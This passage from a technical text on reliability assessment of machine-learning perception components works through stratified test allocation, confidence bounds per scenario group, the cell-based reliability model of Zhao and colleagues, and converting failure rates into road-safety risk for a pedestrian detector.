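Engineers can estimate the shares from recordings in which nobody has marked the pedestrians, so large samples are practical. If they sort 10,000 independent scenes into the three groups, uncertainty in the shares contributes 0.02 percentage points to the standard error. But if the 10,000 scenes come from 200 drives, each in a single condition, they have only 200 independent observations of the weather and light, and the contribution rises to 0.14 points. Combined with the 0.131 points from the tests, this gives a standard error of 0.19 points, which cancels almost all the gain from the optimal allocation.

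A larger sample helps only if it comes from the right population. Chen, Tse and Yu list the usual objections to operational profiles: a new product often has none, its use can change over time, and different users use it differently. A car maker has all three problems when it launches a model in a new country.

One remedy is to report the overall rate for a range of plausible profiles. For the detector, every percentage point of operation that moves from daylight to rainy nights adds 0.2 points to the failure rate. Reviewers can use such figures to see which share needs the most careful measurement.

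Inputs that fit no group need a weight too. If they make up 0.5% of operation and nobody has tested them, their failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall rate could then lie anywhere between about 0.38% and 0.88%, even if engineers knew the three other rates perfectly. (Kinds of scenario that nobody has recorded add a further unknown of this type.)

### What many groups cost

A partition with many groups gives engineers a more detailed picture but leaves fewer tests for each group. Suppose the detector passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and the engineers have divided these equally over groups that are equally common. If n tests in a group show no failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is

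1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Groups | Tests in each | Upper bound for each group | Upper bound if all must hold together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 300 | 0.99% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 100 | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 30 | 9.5% | 22% |

The last column is for claims about every group at once. If engineers state 100 bounds at 95% confidence each, several of them may well be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 100 are right, they can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 100, which raises the bound for each group from 9.5% to about 22%.

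To lower each of the 100 bounds to 0.1%, engineers would need 2,995 failure-free tests per group, or about 300,000 in total. To claim all 100 bounds at once, they would need about 760,000. Hamlet and Taylor call this strategy "divide and founder", because it turns one problem into many that are each harder than the original. They also note that about 4.6 million successful tests drawn from operation give 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million runs. The effort testers usually make, such as one test in each of 100 groups, gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 runs.

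Chen, Tse and Yu show that the usual bound for random testing still applies to the overall failure rate when tests are divided among groups in proportion to how often each group occurs. With 100 equally common groups, the 3,000 tests therefore still support an overall bound of 0.10%. The overall rate can be this low even if one group fails often, because a group that makes up 1% of operation could fail 9.5% of the time and add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

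Other allocations weaken the overall claim. If the engineers had run 1,000 tests in each of the detector's three groups and seen no failures, undetected failures could be concentrated in daylight, and the bound on the overall failure rate would be 0.27%. Equal allocation reliably exposed the rainy-night weakness, but when it finds no failures, it gives less assurance about the average failure rate.

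As with coverage, engineers can improve their figures by merging groups. Merging 100 groups into ten would lower the bound per group from 9.5% to 0.99% without any new tests. The new bound holds for the average failure rate across each merged group, but one of the original groups could still fail nearly 10% of the time. Engineers should therefore fix the groups before testing and state a failure-rate limit for each in the safety argument, with stricter limits for groups where a failure would do more harm.

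### A reliability model with very small cells

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses extremely fine groups, dividing the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. A computer can then generate new test inputs inside a cell and check the classifier's answers without a person labelling the inputs.

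Their running example is a network that sorts points in a unit square into two classes. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights.

1. **Choose the cell size.** Points with different correct answers should lie some minimum distance apart. From the data, the researchers estimated that the answer stays the same within a radius of 0.004013. They chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
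2. **Estimate how often operation reaches each cell.** They place a bell-shaped function on every recorded point, average the functions' values at the centre of the cell, and multiply by the cell's area. This gives the operational probability Oᵢ of cell i. Repeating the calculation on resampled data shows how uncertain it is.
3. **Decide the correct answer.** If all recorded points in a cell have the same label, that label applies to the whole cell. If the labels differ, the researchers assume that the network always fails there. If the cell is empty, they take a majority vote among the network's own answers to random points from it.
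4. **Estimate the failure probability.** They run the network on random points spread evenly over the cell. The share of wrong answers is λᵢ, and the number of points determines its uncertainty.
5. **Combine the cells.** The overall failure rate is Σ Oᵢλᵢ.
6. **Combine the uncertainties.** If E is the estimated value of a quantity and V its variance, the variance of the overall rate is

Σ ( E[λᵢ]² V[Oᵢ] + E[Oᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Oᵢ] )

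The middle term is the stratified variance from above, with cells in place of clusters. The other two terms add the uncertainty in the operational profile, which the stratified formula ignores. For example, a cell with an operational probability of 0.00002 ± 0.000002 and a failure probability of 0.1 ± 0.03 adds 0.000002 to the overall failure rate, with a standard error of about 0.0000006. Nearly all of that error comes from the uncertainty in the failure probability.

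Zhao and colleagues tried the method on three sets of points and on two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (everyday objects).

| Data | Cells checked | Ordinary test error | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial points | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial points | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |
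| MNIST | 170,000 most probable | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 23,000 most probable | 8.53% | 23.4% |

For the points, the estimates are lower than the test error, by a factor of almost ten in one case. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to small input changes rarely altering the networks' predictions. For images, the estimates are higher because small changes alter the predictions of image networks more easily.

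The figures could also be low because the network's own majority vote counts as correct in an empty cell, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell gets a perfect score there. A pedestrian detector that never recognises wheelchair users would vote "no pedestrian" in every such cell and appear faultless. A safety analysis has to find the regions where a network does very badly, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the vote is a strong assumption if such regions exist.

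The stated uncertainty is also doubtful. For the running example, the paper reports an estimate of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. The bound should be about 0.88% under the paper's formula, which adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate. The reported bound matches this formula only if 0.000004 is the standard error rather than the variance.

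Even then it would be too narrow, because the formula treats errors in different cells as independent. The bell-shaped functions in the running example have a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so the probabilities of neighbouring cells come largely from the same recorded points. If the errors in 62,500 equally uncertain cells all went in the same direction, the standard error would be √62,500 = 250 times as large as for independent errors. Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify and offer the model as a first approximation.

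#### The number of cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 0.04 seconds per cell, the two-dimensional running example takes about 42 minutes. With the same cell size, three dimensions would need 15.6 million cells and take a week, and four would need 3.9 billion cells and take five years. Ten dimensions would need about 10²⁴ cells, and a camera image has millions of dimensions.

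For the image collections, Zhao and colleagues therefore used an autoencoder to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and divided this smaller space into cells. They ranked the cells by operational probability and checked only the most probable ones. Even ten intervals in each of 16 dimensions would give 10¹⁶ cells. To test a cell, they still had to make small changes to full images that belonged to it. At 6.74 seconds per cell, checking the 23,000 cells for CIFAR10 takes about 43 hours of computing.

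The overall estimate needs a failure rate for the cells that nobody checks. Zhao and colleagues suggest continuing until the checked cells cover, say, 99% of operation. One option is to assume that the network always fails in the remaining cells, but then the estimate can never fall below 1%, which would be useless for the pedestrian detector, whose true rate is 0.38%. The other is to give the remaining cells the average failure rate of the checked ones. This can make the estimate too low, because ranking by probability puts rare scenarios last, and these may include the most dangerous ones. If the unchecked 1% happened to be the rainy nights, the estimate would be 0.18%, less than half the true rate.

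#### Cells compared with clusters

| | Cells | Clusters used as strata |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Small enough for one correct answer | Broad, with many different scenes |
| Test inputs | Generated by small random changes | Recorded and labelled |
| What the failure rate measures | Sensitivity to small changes around one kind of input | Performance over the real variety of a scenario |
| Number | Grows exponentially with the dimensions | Chosen by the engineers |
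| Main risk | Wrong answers assumed for empty cells | A severe weakness diluted in a large group |

For these cells, the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single number. By this measure, the passing cloud from the section on sensor data is a smaller change (10 levels) than removing the pedestrian (100 levels). But a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge may differ from the background by only five levels, so the cells would have to be smaller than that.

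The assumption that inputs are spread evenly over a cell is also more plausible for sensor noise than for real changes in a scene, because changes such as rain do not alter each pixel independently. Tests within a cell can therefore show that the detector tolerates noise in one rainy image, but testing how well it works in rain requires other rainy images.

Engineers can combine the two approaches by drawing recorded images from each cluster, testing small changes to each one, and weighting the results by the cluster's share of operation. Zhao and colleagues describe a simpler version that averages the results around all the images in a test set. They consider it less rigorous than the full model, but it avoids the empty cells because a person has labelled the image at the centre of each test.

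In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend the cell model and apply it to simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. They knew of only two earlier studies that considered the operational profile when testing machine-learning components, one of which also used stratified sampling.

### From failure rates to risk on the road

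*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the risk in a single scenario from the average risk to society, such as the number of fatal accidents. To calculate the average risk from failure rates per image, engineers multiply each group's failure rate by its share of operation and by the chance that a failure leads to harm, then add up the results.

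Suppose a missed pedestrian leads to a collision once in 10,000 cases in daylight and on dry nights, but once in 2,000 on rainy nights, when the driver also sees less. Per million scenes, there would be 0.09 collisions in daylight, 0.09 on dry nights and 1.0 on rainy nights. Rainy nights would account for about half of the failures but 85% of the collisions. To estimate collisions instead of failures as precisely as possible, engineers should run about 496 of the 1,000 tests in daylight, 156 on dry nights and 348 on rainy nights, which is more than three times as many rainy-night tests as before.

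The chance of harm is hard to measure in tests, and ISO 21448 contains an example that avoids the need for it. The example concerns unintended braking by an automatic emergency brake, which can cause a rear-end collision. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the standard compares unintended braking with the average distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions:

B = M / A

where M is the total distance driven in a year and A is the number of such collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, B is 2 million kilometres. If unintended braking occurs independently and at a constant rate, about 6 million kilometres without an event show with 95% confidence that it is rarer than these collisions. If it happens once, the test has to reach about 9.5 million kilometres. The comparison is cautious in one respect, because most unintended braking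 does not end in a collision.

Such distances make scenario groups attractive because engineers could deliberately test rare, difficult groups instead of waiting to encounter them on the road. Betschinske and colleagues examined proposals for reducing road tests. They asked whether one can calculate the reduction, what threatens its validity, where the argument has gaps, and whether the method works without access to the system's internals. Several approaches looked promising, but all had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace road tests.

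Pressure to accept less evidence is growing as cars become more automated. The draft standard ISO/TS 5083 suggests that a similar amount of test driving seems appropriate for cars that drive themselves under set conditions as for today's assistance systems, which a driver constantly supervises. Betschinske and colleagues note that if engineers derived the test distance for the more automated cars as they do for assistance systems, it would be too long to drive in practice. The suggestion that a similar distance is enough therefore needs another justification.

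Simulation can supply more tests, but only for groups that the simulator reproduces well. The allocation method of Skoglund and colleagues, described earlier, rates each test environment from 1 to 3 on four capabilities, including how faithfully it represents the system under test. In the truck example, the simulator's rating on that capability drops from 2 to 1 when the sun is at most 10 degrees above the horizon and within 10 degrees of a critical direction. The method then assigns the required tests to the scale truck.

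This check matters for estimating the failure rate as well as for finding failures. If a simulator shows the pedestrian detector failing on 5% of rainy nights instead of 20%, the stratified estimate falls from 0.38% to 0.23%. Running thousands more simulated tests would narrow the uncertainty around the wrong figure without correcting it. Engineers should compare simulated and real failure rates in each group before combining them, starting with the groups that contribute most to the risk.
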